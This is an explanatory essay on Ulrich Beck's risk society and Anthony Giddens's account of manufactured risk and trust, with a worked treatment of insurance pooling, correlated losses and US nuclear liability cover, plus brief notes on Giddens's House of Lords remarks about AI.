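# Ulrich Beck's risk society: uninsurable dangers, organized irresponsibility and catastrophic AI risk

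## What did Ulrich Beck mean by a risk society?

In sociology, a risk society is one increasingly preoccupied with dangers that its own industry, science and technology have produced. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) introduced the idea in his 1986 book *Risikogesellschaft*. His examples then were radioactivity, pesticides in food and dying forests; later he added climate change, financial crises and terrorism. Beck thought such dangers differed in kind from nineteenth-century factory accidents. They cross borders, nobody can see or smell them, and they do not fit the rules that engineers, courts and insurers had worked out for accidents.

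Beck was born in Stolp, a German town that is now Słupsk in Poland, and grew up in Hanover, where his family had fled at the end of the Second World War. He gave up law after one semester, as Rasborg recounts in *Ulrich Beck* (2021), and studied sociology in Munich. He taught in Münster and Bamberg, returned to Munich as professor in 1992, and from 1997 also held a visiting post at the London School of Economics. With his wife, the sociologist Elisabeth Beck-Gernsheim, he wrote on love and family life. He had published on work and the professions before 1986, but *Risikogesellschaft* made him well known. It sold some 60,000 copies in five years, according to Scott Lash and Brian Wynne's introduction to the English translation, *Risk Society* (1992). Few post-war books in social science, apart from textbooks, had sold as well.

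### Chernobyl

The book's timing helped its reception. Beck had already finished his manuscript when a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. He added a second preface shortly before printing, and readers could take the whole book as a commentary on the disaster, as the historian Gabriele Metzler observed in *Demokratisierung des Risikos?* (2010). In that preface, quoted in HSPV NRW's *Risikogesellschaft* (2020), Beck remarked that his text now read like a flat description of the present.

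Fallout from Chernobyl reached most of the Northern Hemisphere. Hohenemser and Renn put the number of immediate deaths at 31 and the number of people exposed to fallout, at widely varying levels, at nearly 400 million. People in Finland would not have known about the fallout without instruments. According to a Finnish obituary of Beck, *Ulrich Beck (1944–2015), metodologisen kosmopolitanismin sosiologi* (2015), concentrations there peaked on the evening of 28 April, when instruments found more than thirty radioactive substances in the air.

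Beck's (1987) essay *Die Entmündigung der Sinne* is about that dependence. *Entmündigung* is the German legal word for declaring an adult unfit to manage their own affairs, and Beck applied it to the senses. He wrote that if the weather services had failed, the media had kept quiet and the experts had not quarrelled, nobody would have noticed anything. Lettuce was as green and crisp as ever. The farmer could not sell it, whether it was contaminated or people merely believed it was.

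Beck then distinguished the physical danger from the picture of it that ministries, companies, journalists and rival experts put together, and both from what ordinary people come to know, always at "fourth hand". Each can vary independently of the others. He used this distinction to explain why the public mood swung abruptly after the accident from alarm to an aggressive calm. He thought both reactions could come from having to live with something unimaginable. People who had taken for granted that they could judge their own surroundings discovered that they could not, an experience he called an "anthropological shock".

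He also argued that Chernobyl had put an end to "the others". Hunger and violence had always left some people safe behind a boundary, but the radioactive cloud crossed a frontier that two military blocs guarded with millions of soldiers. Beck criticized people who still spoke of a "communist reactor", as if the danger belonged to the other side.

Beck admitted in the essay that, as of early 1987, the fallout had not killed or injured anyone in Central Europe. He concluded that what counted as "dangerous" now depended on where officials set the limit. A reader could just as well conclude that people's fear was out of proportion to the harm.

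### From distributing wealth to distributing dangers

The book's opening argument, written before the accident, is about distribution. Sociologists since Marx and Weber had asked how a society divides its wealth and makes the division look legitimate. In a poor society that question takes precedence over others, and people put up with the factory's smoke because the factory feeds them. Beck argued that in rich countries, rising productivity and the welfare state had greatly reduced real want, but the same growth in productivity had released hazards on a scale not seen before. These societies therefore faced the question of how dangers are distributed as well as how wealth is.

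Wealth is scarce and people want it, whereas dangers are plentiful and everyone tries to avoid them, deny them or pass them on. Dangers are also harder to see than possessions. A German expert council had reported in 1985 that there was pesticide in mothers' milk, but detecting it takes a laboratory, and someone then has to connect the finding with a cause. Beck imagined a woman in a flat in suburban Munich nursing her three-month-old son. The pesticide in her milk connects her to the chemical industry, and to farmers whom European agricultural rules have pushed into overfertilizing, though she could not tell this from anything in the flat.

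Beck acknowledged that earlier ages had also been filthy and dangerous. Columbus took risks, but they were personal ones. Sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century, Beck reported, choked on the fumes before they could drown. But anyone could smell that river, and its condition came from a lack of hygienic technology, whereas the newer hazards came from too much production.

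Beck used German farming to illustrate how these dangers travel. Between 1951 and 1983, farmers raised their use of artificial fertilizer from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare. Yields grew more slowly, doubling for grain and rising by a fifth for potatoes, while soil fertility fell and the animals and plants that farming relies on disappeared. Beck called this the boomerang effect: sooner or later the danger comes back to those who produced it or profited from it. His best-known line, "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", expresses the same idea. It goes further than the rest of the chapter, which accepts that many risks are still concentrated among the poor, and critics have argued over it ever since.

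Beck wrote that West Germany did not yet live in a risk society, but that since the early 1970s at the latest it had no longer faced only the old conflicts over scarcity.

### Risk and catastrophe

In engineering and insurance, "risk" normally means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, a quantity people can calculate. Beck wanted to describe dangers that cannot be calculated. Fifteen years after the book appeared, he told Mads Sørensen in *Interview med Ulrich Beck* that he had written it without drawing on the specialist literature, and had learned only afterwards that the term had the very meaning there that he wanted to avoid. Metzler similarly complains that the book does not clearly separate "risk" from "danger", and hardly discusses whether risks exist objectively or people construct them.

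Beck (2006), *Living in the world risk society*, a lecture he gave at the London School of Economics, contains his settled definition of risk as the anticipation of catastrophe. A risk therefore lasts only until the catastrophe happens. A terrorist attack is a catastrophe, and once it happens, the risk is of another attack, or of inflation, war and the loss of civil liberties. Part of this idea was already in his work in 1986. The same expert council had found that nitrate from fertilizer had barely reached the deep groundwater, but feared that it would within years or decades. Although nobody had yet drunk a harmful glass of water, Beck counted the nitrate as a risk because the expected future already gave people a reason to act.

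Risk in this sense also requires a human decision. A believer facing plague or flood could pray and find a meaning in the disaster. If the danger follows from somebody's choice of reactor or coolant, people will ask who chose, even where the law has no answer. Beck called the underlying condition manufactured uncertainty. It arises from the very effort to master nature through science and technology, so past experience offers little guide. Better science does not remove it. Beck told a group of scholars in Munich, whose reflections Culver, Egner and colleagues (2011) collected in *Revisiting Risk Society*, that even the best science keeps turning up further risks.

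### Why Beck spoke of modernity's victory

Beck divided modern history into first and second modernity. First modernity was industrial society, with its factories, nation-states, faith in science, and confidence that it could control the side effects of progress or at least pay for them. In second modernity, those side effects undermine the institutions that held this confidence. Beck called the transition reflexive modernization. He chiefly meant that modernization now acts on itself, though many readers take "reflexive" to mean that modern people have grown more thoughtful. Having dissolved the feudal order of estates and inherited privilege in the nineteenth century, modernization is now dissolving industrial society.

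Institutions respond by changing what they try to control. Culver, a historian in the Munich group, reports that Beck contrasted the late nineteenth century with the present. In the earlier period, factory owners could blame workers for their injuries, and society slowly stopped treating such accidents as a matter of moral blame. Today, governments try to prevent dangers that most people have never experienced.

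Beck called this a victory rather than a crisis because the damage in his cases comes from things that work, not from stagnation or bad science. Fertilizer raises yields, so farmers spread more of it, which damages the soil. Industry makes people rich, and its emissions change the climate. Scientists succeed through methodical doubt, and eventually they apply that doubt to each other's assurances in public, until laypeople no longer know which expert to believe. Because the gain and the harm have the same source, pressing on with the same methods increases both. Beck therefore pictured industrial society leaving without a revolution or an election, by "the back stairs of side effects".

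This also explains his politics. Beck argued that modernity had hardly begun, against the many intellectuals of the 1980s who held that it was over. In his view, industrial society had exempted large areas from modern principles. Companies and laboratories made decisions that changed everyone's life without any vote, and scientists doubted everything except the foundations of their own work. His remedy was more modernity, with doubt and democratic argument extended to these areas.

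Beck concedes in the preface to the 1986 book that it does not proceed as empirical research and has no methodological safeguards. Metzler finds the evidence often vague and the book's three strands only loosely joined. The third strand, besides the dangers and reflexive modernization, is a long argument that people have lost the support of class and family and must now manage their lives as individuals. Fertilizer and carbon dioxide fit Beck's idea that the dangers come from modernity's victories, but the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which he describes at length, fits it much less well. By his own account, hazardous plants move to poor countries where safety rules exist on paper and managers know that nobody will enforce them, which looks like a result of too little modernity.

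### Three features of global risks

By 2006 Beck had summed up what was new about these dangers in three features. The first, which he called de-localization, is that neither their causes nor their consequences stay in one place. They spread across borders, as climate change does. They also spread over time, and here his example was nuclear waste, whose harm may take so long to appear that nobody can reliably determine its extent. And they spread through society, as in a financial crisis, where the chains of effects are so long that nobody can say with confidence who caused what.

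Beck's boldest claim was that some modern dangers cannot be calculated. His example was CFCs, gases that manufacturers used as coolants. In 1974, about forty-five years after CFCs were discovered, the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. No one could have suspected this when CFCs came into use, so no calculation of their dangers could have included it. Beck drew on the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1937 had distinguished questions of probability from those, such as the price of copper twenty years ahead, for which there is no scientific basis for any probability.

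The CFC case proves less than Beck wanted. He held that the consequences of global risks are incalculable "in principle", but chemists did identify this danger after it had been unknown for decades. He also conflated ozone loss with global warming, which is a separate problem, though CFCs contribute to both. His argument is stronger for rare disasters. He had written in 1987 that engineers offer only probable safety, and that their figures would remain true even if three or four more nuclear plants blew up, since an event with a tiny probability may still happen tomorrow. After the Fukushima reactor disaster in March 2011, the journalist Andreas Zielcke interviewed Beck for *Ein strategisch inszenierter Irrtum* (2011). In a passage that HSPV NRW reproduces, Beck said that, as far as he knew, nobody had found an adequate answer to how people can deal rationally with a risk they have never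 experienced.

The remaining feature is non-compensability. First modernity tolerated accidents because the losses could be compensated, in practice through insurance. But no payment can restore a climate that has changed irreversibly. Beck followed the French theorist François Ewald, who argued that when compensation is impossible, it gives way to precaution, the attempt to prevent harms before anyone has proved that they will occur. Beck saw that once governments must guard against unproven dangers, they act on suspicion and imagination as well as knowledge, and the line between reason and hysteria blurs. Ministers suffer more for having done nothing than for having overreacted, so overreacting is safer for their careers.

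### From *Risk Society* to *The Metamorphosis of the World*

Beck kept revising the theory until he died. Rasborg counts four phases: the risk society of 1986, the "world risk society" and the theory of cosmopolitanism (both of which he dates to 1996), and the unfinished theory of metamorphosis. Beck had already observed in the 1986 book that pollution crosses borders, but the factories, farms and families he described there were mostly West German. In the 1990s he made the whole world his unit of analysis.

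The dangers in Beck's earlier work were side effects that nobody intended. *World at Risk* (2009), which followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, extended his theory to include catastrophes that people seek. In the 2006 lecture, he distinguished terrorism from ecological and financial dangers. He also warned that genetic modification, communications technology and artificial intelligence could together break the state's monopoly of force and open the way to an "individualization of war". Beck now also argued that because a risk is an event that people expect, somebody has to make it visible through images, scenarios and news, which he called the staging of risk.

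Beck also changed his slogan about smog, without saying so. In the lecture, he said "the first law of world risk society" was that catastrophic risk follows the poor, citing the Asian tsunami and Hurricane Katrina.

Katrina also led Beck towards his last theme, the good that a catastrophe, or the expectation of one, might do without anyone having planned it. He said the storm had within days confronted Americans with a largely racialized poverty that no movement or party had managed to put before them. In the title of an article, Rasborg called this a shift from "the bads of goods" to "the goods of bads". LMU Munich's list of Beck's journal articles, *Ulrich Beck* (2017), includes a 2015 paper on "Emancipatory Catastrophism". Beck died on New Year's Day 2015, and *The Metamorphosis of the World* was published in 2016 from the draft he left. Rasborg regards it as a new departure in several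 respects. The book is more hopeful than its subject would suggest, but because it was a draft, much of the argument is undeveloped.

### "But we have never been safer"

Most people who meet the theory soon object that people in rich countries live longer than their ancestors did and are less threatened by accidents, violence and disease. Beck raised this objection himself in the 2006 lecture, saying that to someone from a war-torn region, European worries must look like "luxury risks" inflated by the media. He recalled a distinguished colleague in Britain who asked whether the theory did not have a "German taste", a taste of security and wealth, and said that Britain could not afford to be a risk society. A couple of months later, the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis broke out in Britain.

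The anecdote is funny but does not settle the question. Beck's real reply rests on his definition of risk as the anticipation of catastrophe. On this definition, it does not matter whether the world is objectively safer than all earlier ones, because people who expect destruction feel compelled to act, and governments and companies have to respond. This is hard to fault as a claim about politics, and it explains why safety statistics so seldom calm anyone. But a definition cannot show that the expectations are reasonable, nor can it establish Beck's much stronger claim of 1986, that the hazards themselves had grown to an unprecedented extent.

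The 1986 book does contain a better answer. Beck wrote there that any probability of an accident is too large when one accident means annihilation. Life expectancy reflects only the disasters that have happened, so a country could have an excellent record until the day of a nuclear war. The objection therefore loses most of its force for dangers of that kind, but not for pesticide residues, lead and dirty air, which take up far more of the book. If these were shortening lives on the scale that Beck's language implied, the effect would by now show in the life expectancy figures.

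## How does Anthony Giddens explain manufactured risk and trust in experts?

Beck mostly wrote about what modern dangers do to institutions. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens, born in 1938, approached risk through trust and wanted to know how people live among those dangers without constant dread. He taught at Cambridge, became director of the London School of Economics in 1997 and entered the House of Lords as a Labour peer in 2004. He often quoted Beck, and in 1994 the two men and Scott Lash published a book of debate, *Reflexive Modernization*.

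### Boarding an aircraft

Giddens (1990), in *The Consequences of Modernity*, argued that modern institutions lift social relations out of local settings and rebuild them across great distances, which he called disembedding. Money does this by letting people who will never meet trade with each other. So do expert systems, his term for the technical and professional knowledge that organizes people's surroundings. One of his examples is air travel.

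Giddens defined trust as confidence in the reliability of a person or system, which expresses faith either in somebody's honour or love, or in the correctness of technical principles. He argued that people need to trust a system only when they don't fully understand how it works. A villager crossing a river in a neighbour's boat could have judged both the boat and the neighbour. An airline passenger needs trust because she can't judge the plane, or the designers, mechanics and controllers she will never meet who make it safe to fly.

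Her faith has some grounds, since planes rarely crash, airlines publish their deaths per passenger mile, and public agencies monitor manufacturers. Giddens thought such reasons mattered but fell short of knowledge, so trust must also have other sources. One is school, where teachers present science as a set of first principles that nobody doubts. Only those who study it for years learn how much scientists dispute, so most people leave with a general respect for technical expertise. Another is lack of choice. Somebody who dislikes fluoride can buy bottled water, but hardly anyone could give up piped water altogether.

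Giddens used the term "access points" for places where laypeople meet an expert system's representatives, such as the door of an aircraft. Passengers know that the cabin crew did not design the wings, yet he thought the crew's studied calm probably reassured them as much as any safety statistics. Meeting the crew also reminds passengers that fallible people run the system, so people can lose trust at access points as well as gain it. Experts therefore keep much of their work out of sight. Giddens observed that patients would trust hospital staff less if they knew about every mistake on the wards. Experts need reassurance too, which is partly why academics travel long distances to present short papers to each other.

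An airline passenger can calmly read a magazine in flight. Giddens attributed this calm to ontological security, people's basic confidence that they and the world around them will carry on as expected. He followed the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson in tracing it to infancy, when a baby learns that a parent who leaves will come back. This early trust acts as an "emotional inoculation" against later anxieties, and daily routine keeps renewing it. When routine breaks down, anxiety overwhelms people. The theory plausibly explains why a calm announcement helps during turbulence, but Giddens took its account of infancy from psychoanalysis without testing it.

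### When the experts do not know either

In *Risk and Responsibility*, Giddens (1999) distinguished external risk from manufactured risk. External risk strikes individuals unexpectedly, but often enough across a population for actuaries to predict it and insurers to cover it. He said the welfare state was built for external risk and treated sickness, disability and unemployment as accidents of fate. Science and technology create manufactured risk, and there is little past experience from which to calculate it. The concept is nearly the same as Beck's manufactured uncertainty. Giddens linked the growth of manufactured risk to what he called the end of nature. At some point in the previous fifty years, people had begun to worry more about what they had done to nature than about what nature might do to them. He brought the same ideas to a general audience in the BBC's 1999 Reith Lectures.

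Giddens's distinction between external and manufactured risk depends on both whether people caused a danger and whether anyone can predict it, and the two criteria often conflict. Plane crashes and car accidents are human-made, yet insurers have long records from which to predict them. Giddens treats sickness as an external risk, though he pointed out that a large proportion of illness is related to how people live. The term "manufactured risk" works best for dangers that are both human-made and hard to predict, such as those of a new technology with no accident record.

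Manufactured risks strain the kind of trust that an airline passenger places in experts. People can tolerate an expert's mistake, but Giddens thought it more damaging when experts had not grasped the full extent of a danger, because laypeople then doubt expertise itself. His later example was smoking, which doctors had once encouraged as a way to relax. Access points, where laypeople meet representatives of expert systems, help little here. The cabin crew can reassure the passenger about the landing, but nobody she meets on board can answer for the flight's contribution to global warming.

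More research does not necessarily restore confidence either, because scientists advance by revising their claims. Giddens thought that laypeople had long been sheltered from these revisions because science affected their lives less. By the 1990s they were seeing them in everyday matters such as whether to drink red wine. Researchers had treated it as harmful and then found benefits in moderate drinking, and nobody could be sure what they would find next.

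### Scaremongering or cover-up

An official who takes a danger seriously has to make a fuss about it, or nobody will act. If the danger then proves slight, people accuse the official of scaremongering. If the official reassures people and they fall ill, they call it a cover-up. Giddens noticed that a warning can seem unnecessary because it worked. If a government frightens people into safer sex and AIDS then spreads less than experts predicted, the public will ask why it scared everyone.

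Giddens's main case was the BSE crisis. British ministers had said that the risk from beef was small and that scientists agreed. When he lectured in May 1998, he still thought the disease might not affect people. It did, and its human form has killed fewer than 200 people in Britain, enough to discredit the reassurances but far fewer than the most alarming forecasts predicted.

Beck thought that ministers suffer less for overreacting than for doing nothing. Giddens saw drawbacks to both. His AIDS example suggests that a government that has raised one apparent false alarm will find it harder to make people listen to its next warning.

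Some governments responded to this uncertainty by adopting the precautionary principle. In the 1980s several continental European countries acted against acid rain while Britain waited for proof. Giddens doubted that the principle could serve as a general rule, because nobody can weigh the benefits and dangers of an innovation in advance, and sometimes boldness is better. He preferred a narrower version, in which firms must think through a product's whole life, including its disposal, before they sell it.

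He also wanted the public to debate new technologies early, and suggested that this might have prevented the BSE disaster, which had cost Britain perhaps £6 billion. He expected such debate to ease the dilemma, though, not resolve it. Elsewhere in the lecture he argued that BSE had vindicated protesters against the treatment of veal calves, whom critics had called sentimental. Their unease about industrial farming was reasonable, but it was not a warning about a particular disease in cattle.

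### Riding the juggernaut

Giddens compared modernity to a juggernaut, "a runaway engine of enormous power" that humanity can steer to some extent but that may rush out of control. The word comes from a Hindu deity whose followers were said to throw themselves under the wheels of his processional car. Max Weber had pictured modern life as a cage of bureaucratic routine, and Marx had pictured it as a monster that people could tame because they had made it. Giddens thought modernity could be exhilarating and never suggested abandoning it. He admitted that his image is too tidy, since modernity is made up of conflicting forces and does not follow a single path.

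Giddens argued that people cannot fully steer modern society, partly because systems have design faults and partly because actions have unintended consequences. He added a reason specific to social life, which he called reflexivity. People constantly revise what they do in the light of new information about it. Couples who know the divorce rate may arrange their property differently or decide not to marry, and their decisions change the institution of marriage that sociologists were studying. Economists' ideas about capital and investment have likewise become part of how people run businesses. So control over society does not grow in step with knowledge about it.

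Nobody can test claims about the largest dangers unless the catastrophe happens. When Giddens was writing, scientists put the threshold for a nuclear winter at between 500 and 2,000 warheads, less than a tenth of the world's stock, but only a war could have confirmed the figure. Deterrence is similarly hard to test, since the absence of nuclear war so far could be due to deterrence or to luck. Giddens thought experts were likely to be as divided as everyone else on such questions.

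Giddens described four ways of living with these risks. Most people practise pragmatic acceptance and get on with the day's tasks. One person told the psychologist Dorothy Rowe that the only way to live with the possibility of nuclear war was not to think about it, though appalling visions still came. Others keep an Enlightenment faith that science will find solutions, or turn to cynicism and black humour, as in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Still others join social movements to fight the danger, which Giddens called radical engagement. He believed that even calm people feel an unconscious dread. This claim is hard to test, because he could count both anxiety and its absence as evidence for it.

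### Where Giddens and Beck part

Beck described how the public mood after Chernobyl swung from alarm to an aggressive calm. One explanation, based on Giddens's theory, is that people need to return to their routines. Beck himself was interested in the ministries and companies that had failed to protect anyone. Giddens did adopt Beck's phrase "organized irresponsibility" for harms that many people cause and nobody answers for. Yet in 1990 he had written that no specific individuals or groups were responsible for the dangers of modernity, which he called a juggernaut, or could be made to "set things right". Beck better recognized that somebody decides to build each reactor.

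Beck and Giddens also valued risk differently. Beck came to define risk as the anticipation of catastrophe, which leaves little room for a good risk. Giddens traced the word to explorers and admired successful risk-takers. He found it remarkable that Beck's *Risk Society* and Peter Bernstein's *Against the Gods*, a popular history of risk in finance, made no reference to each other. Giddens thought a good welfare state should help people take responsible risks, such as leaving benefits for a job or getting out of a violent relationship. Beck had hope too, but he placed it in the political change that a shared danger might provoke.

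Giddens's definition of risk also spared him a common objection to Beck, that rising life expectancy shows life has become safer. He said explicitly that a risk society need not be more dangerous than earlier societies, because its distinguishing feature is its preoccupation with safety and the future. This claim fits less well with his 1990 book, where he argued that modernity had also changed the objective dangers, with nuclear war as the main example.

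Beck and Giddens use "reflexive" in overlapping but different senses. For Beck, side effects drive reflexive modernization, so a society can undergo it without anyone noticing. For Giddens, the change comes from people responding to information, as when couples respond to the divorce figures. By 1998 he was also using Beck's term "reflexive modernization" for a society coming to terms with the limits of the modern order.

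In his joint book with Beck and Giddens, Lash objected that both men described reflexivity too much as a matter of knowledge and judgment, and neglected feeling, taste and shared meanings. He also thought they had detached individuals from the groups and social structures that determine who gets information and the chance to use it.

The charge that Giddens is too cognitive fits his picture of shoppers sifting scientific claims about beef and wine, but it applies much less to his theory of trust, which rests on infancy, habit and the unconscious. The charge of individualism is harder to answer. Giddens acknowledged that choice depends on class and income, but he also said that middle-class people who opted out of public welfare were "in a certain sense" right to do so, because the system had been designed for another kind of risk. He said much less about people who could not afford to leave.

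### Giddens on artificial intelligence

In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed a committee, including Giddens, to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. It published its report, *AI in the UK*, in 2018. In *A Magna Carta for the digital age*, Giddens explained that the members had interviewed some sixty experts and tried to separate remote, apocalyptic visions from real dangers. He compared the big technology companies to medieval kings in need of a charter. The committee proposed a charter under which nobody should ever give AI autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

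When the Lords debated the report that November, in the *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), Giddens said he thought there were good logical reasons why machines would never match or surpass human intelligence in general, but he did not say what they were. He expected AI to change life by spreading everywhere, and pointed out that computers already did most of the flying on large passenger planes. He told a joke about the ideal cockpit crew, a pilot and a dog, in which the pilot feeds the dog and the dog bites the pilot if he tries to touch anything. In the terms of Giddens's 1990 book, that pilot is only an access point, there to reassure the passengers.

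In *Algorithms*, a Lords debate on public sector decision-making in February 2020, Giddens (2020) said that AI had cut the genetic analysis of the coronavirus in one Chinese province from days to thirty minutes, and that people did not know exactly how. He asked how anyone could get accountability from systems "whose reasoning is opaque to us". This is a deeper problem for his theory because the airline passenger relies on engineers who understand the plane even though she does not. If the engineers cannot follow the system's reasoning either, she is trusting little more than its track record.

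By July 2023, ChatGPT had appeared and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had called AI an existential threat. In another Lords debate, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Giddens (2023) said he had never seen anything like generative AI but did not "wholly agree" with Hinton. He argued that science depends on social institutions, which machines cannot simply replace. He expected people and intelligent machines to merge gradually, and saw little prospect of reversing this.

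Giddens's argument is about whether machines could take over the work of science. They might do enormous damage even if they couldn't, and the juggernaut he described in 1990 needed no intelligence to run out of control. Another Labour peer, Chandos (2023), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, said the same day that the existential risk was not "to be lightly dismissed as scaremongering". Giddens had told the lawyers in 1998 that nobody can know beforehand whether a warning is scaremongering.

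## How does insurance put a price on danger, and where did Beck say it stops?

In Beck's view, insurers have a strong reason to judge warnings correctly, because they lose money when they underestimate a danger and lose customers when they exaggerate it. He therefore treated the limit of private insurance as the point where calculable risk ends. Whether this is a good test depends on why insurers refuse coverage.

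### Pooling and premiums

Hogarth (2002), in *Insurance and safety after September 11, 2001*, gives the example of a computer owner who pays a fixed premium in return for the insurer's promise to replace the computer if it is stolen. The owner accepts a small certain loss to avoid a small chance of a larger one. The insurer can afford the promise because it makes the same one to thousands of people and knows from its records how many computers are stolen each year. In the collection by Culver and colleagues, the historian Uwe Lübken traces the industry to a fourteenth-century contract between Genoese sea traders.

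Insurers can easily cover a danger that meets four conditions. Many people face similar losses that happen independently of each other. Past records show roughly how often the losses occur. The largest possible loss is known. Customers have little influence over the event. If people stop locking their doors once they have a policy, for example, past burglary records no longer show how often burglaries will occur.

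Beck's argument depends heavily on whether losses are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each has a 1 per cent chance of producing a claim for 10,000 dollars this year. The average cost is 100 dollars per policy. For a single policy, the standard deviation, or how far results typically stray from the average, is about 995 dollars. If the losses are independent, good and bad luck largely cancel out across the pool, and the standard deviation of the average cost falls to about 10 dollars. Leaving aside its running costs, an insurer that charges 130 dollars per policy will almost never lose money.

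Now suppose the losses tend slightly to come together, as when houses on one river flood in the same week. Statisticians measure this tendency by a correlation, which is 0 for independent losses and 1 for losses that always coincide. With a correlation of only 0.05 between any two policies, the average cost is still 100 dollars, but the standard deviation is about 223 dollars. The general formula is:

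variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Here σ² is the variance of one policy's loss (the square of its standard deviation), ρ is the correlation between any two policies, and n is the number of policies. The variance of the total has one term for each of the n policies and one for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of policies, so in a large pool the pairs dominate. Dividing the variance of the total by n² gives the formula for the average. As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but ρ does not change. The table gives the standard deviation of the average cost per policy, in dollars.

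| Policies in the pool | Independent losses | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 243 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 223 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 222 |

With correlated losses, the insurer pays out little in most years and several hundred dollars per policy in a few. To survive a year two standard deviations worse than average, it needs about 120 dollars per policy if losses are independent and about 545 dollars if they are correlated. It must hold the difference as capital or buy cover from reinsurers, companies that insure insurers, and it passes the cost on to customers. If the possible losses are large enough, customers won't accept a premium high enough to cover that cost. The insurer in this example knows every probability exactly, so a danger can be uninsurable even when people can calculate it.

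### From fault to risk

Insurance also changed how people thought about blame. François Ewald, the French theorist whom Beck followed on precaution, traced this change in *The Birth of Solidarity*, a history of the welfare state first published in 1986, the same year as *Risikogesellschaft*. He began with the rising number of industrial accidents in nineteenth-century France. Liberal law assumed that individuals answer for their own conduct, so a worker who lost an arm had to show that the employer was at fault.

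Often neither the employer nor the injured worker had done anything wrong. Machines injured a fairly steady number of workers every year, however careful people were, and once statisticians could show this, lawmakers could treat accidents as a normal cost of industry. The French law of 1898 on workplace accidents did so by requiring employers to compensate injured workers at a fixed rate, whoever was to blame. In return, workers gave up the chance to sue for full damages. Ewald saw this as a break in legal thinking, with risk replacing fault as the usual basis for compensation. In the twentieth century, governments extended the same reasoning to other misfortunes.

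Ewald (2019), in *The Values of Insurance*, described the history of insurance as the story of modern morality. He called insurance "the offspring of capital" and argued that people had not always felt a need for the security it offers. In a feudal economy, property was tied to the land and people relied on family, religion or guild.

Beck told the Munich group that insurance was "the key answer" to the uncertainties of industrial society. It let employers and workers stop fighting over guilt and argue about rates instead. In Beck's terms, it is one of the main institutions of first modernity.

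### Where Beck drew the line

Beck credited the American economist Frank Knight, along with Keynes, with seeing early that some of the future cannot be calculated. In 1921 Knight distinguished between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they do not. A champagne maker knows that a nearly constant share of bottles will burst, and can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. Keynes regarded life expectancy as only slightly uncertain, which is why life insurance works. Beck complained that economists had since forgotten the distinction.

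In his writings after 1986, Beck argued that nuclear, chemical and genetic hazards undermine each of the foundations of insurance. Money cannot make up for the worst losses, and past cases give little guide to the odds. Emergency plans assume that ambulances and hospitals can cope with the worst case, but these hazards could overwhelm them. Insurers also assume that an accident ends. A car crash is over in seconds, but radiation may cause cancers decades later, including in people not yet born at the time of the accident.

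Beck then proposed a practical test: a society has passed from calculable risks to uncontrollable dangers where private insurers refuse to cover them. The sociologist Mads Sørensen, who had interviewed Beck, also placed non-calculable and therefore uninsurable risks at the centre of the theory. Beck used this test against engineers who assured the public that a reactor disaster was too unlikely to worry about. If insurers believed the engineers, they would gladly collect premiums for an event that would never happen. Beck concluded that the assurance was empty because insurers, who were business people and could not be dismissed as protesters, refused to provide cover.

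The argument has a gap, because insurers can believe the engineers and still refuse coverage. A low probability may not persuade them if the possible loss exceeds their capital or if many losses would come at once. They also cover events for which they have hardly any statistics. Hogarth mentions singers who insure their voices and pianists who insure their hands. An insurer can guess at a price for these because the contract limits what it could lose. Beck treated unknown odds and large losses as one problem, but insurers often accept unknown odds if they can cap the loss.

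### Nuclear power in the 1950s

Nuclear power was Beck's favourite example, and almost seventy years of American records can be used to test it. In the mid-1950s electricity companies were wary of building reactors because an accident might ruin them. Insurers responded in 1956 by forming pools, in which many companies each took a small share of every policy. According to *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an actuarial paper of the late 1950s, one liability pool had 141 members and could cover $46.5 million per risk, and another had 105 members and could cover $13.5 million. Together they offered $60 million, while no other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million of liability cover.

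Insurers offered the nuclear industry four times as much coverage as they had offered anyone else, but utilities and reactor makers feared far larger claims, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. It limited total liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million, of which private insurers would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the other $500 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), these limits were crucial in establishing the industry, which still considers them a prerequisite for building any new reactor in the United States.

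The insurers describe their problem in terms similar to Beck's. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), drew much of its chapter on insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that now writes all these policies. According to the report, serious accidents have been so rare that "actuarial assessments are not possible". Insurers sell cover despite this, which is Knight's uncertainty. Underwriters use their judgment, comparing reactors by type, size, location, containment and operating history. They also treat the industry as a single customer over many decades, so that past and future premiums help to pay for a loss.

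The same report estimates the chance of an accident that damages a reactor core somewhere in the United States at about 0.5 per cent a year, or one every two hundred years, with the caveat that such estimates can be highly uncertain. Spread over 94 reactors, this is about one accident every 19,000 years for each. If every such accident used up a $500 million policy, insurers would pay out an average of about $27,000 a year per reactor. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average premium for a site with one reactor in 2025 as about $1.1 million, some forty times as much.

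Even an insurer that fully trusted the engineers would charge well above the average cost, so this gap does not prove that insurers distrust them, though Beck could have read it that way. The gap is smaller than it looks, because premiums also pay for administration and minor claims, and the pool refunds some of the money when losses stay low. The small number of reactors explains much of the rest. Even if accidents at different plants were completely independent, the standard deviation of the yearly number of accidents would be fourteen times the average, compared with a tenth of the average in the pool of 10,000 policies.

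Price-Anderson requires operators of large reactors to buy as much private cover as is available on reasonable terms, so the pool's limit is a fair record of what insurers have been willing to offer. Arceneaux and colleagues list the limits per site, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Limit at the time | In 2019 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 546 |
| 1975 | 125 | 594 |
| 1988 | 200 | 432 |
| 2003 | 300 | 417 |
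| 2017 | 450 | 450 |

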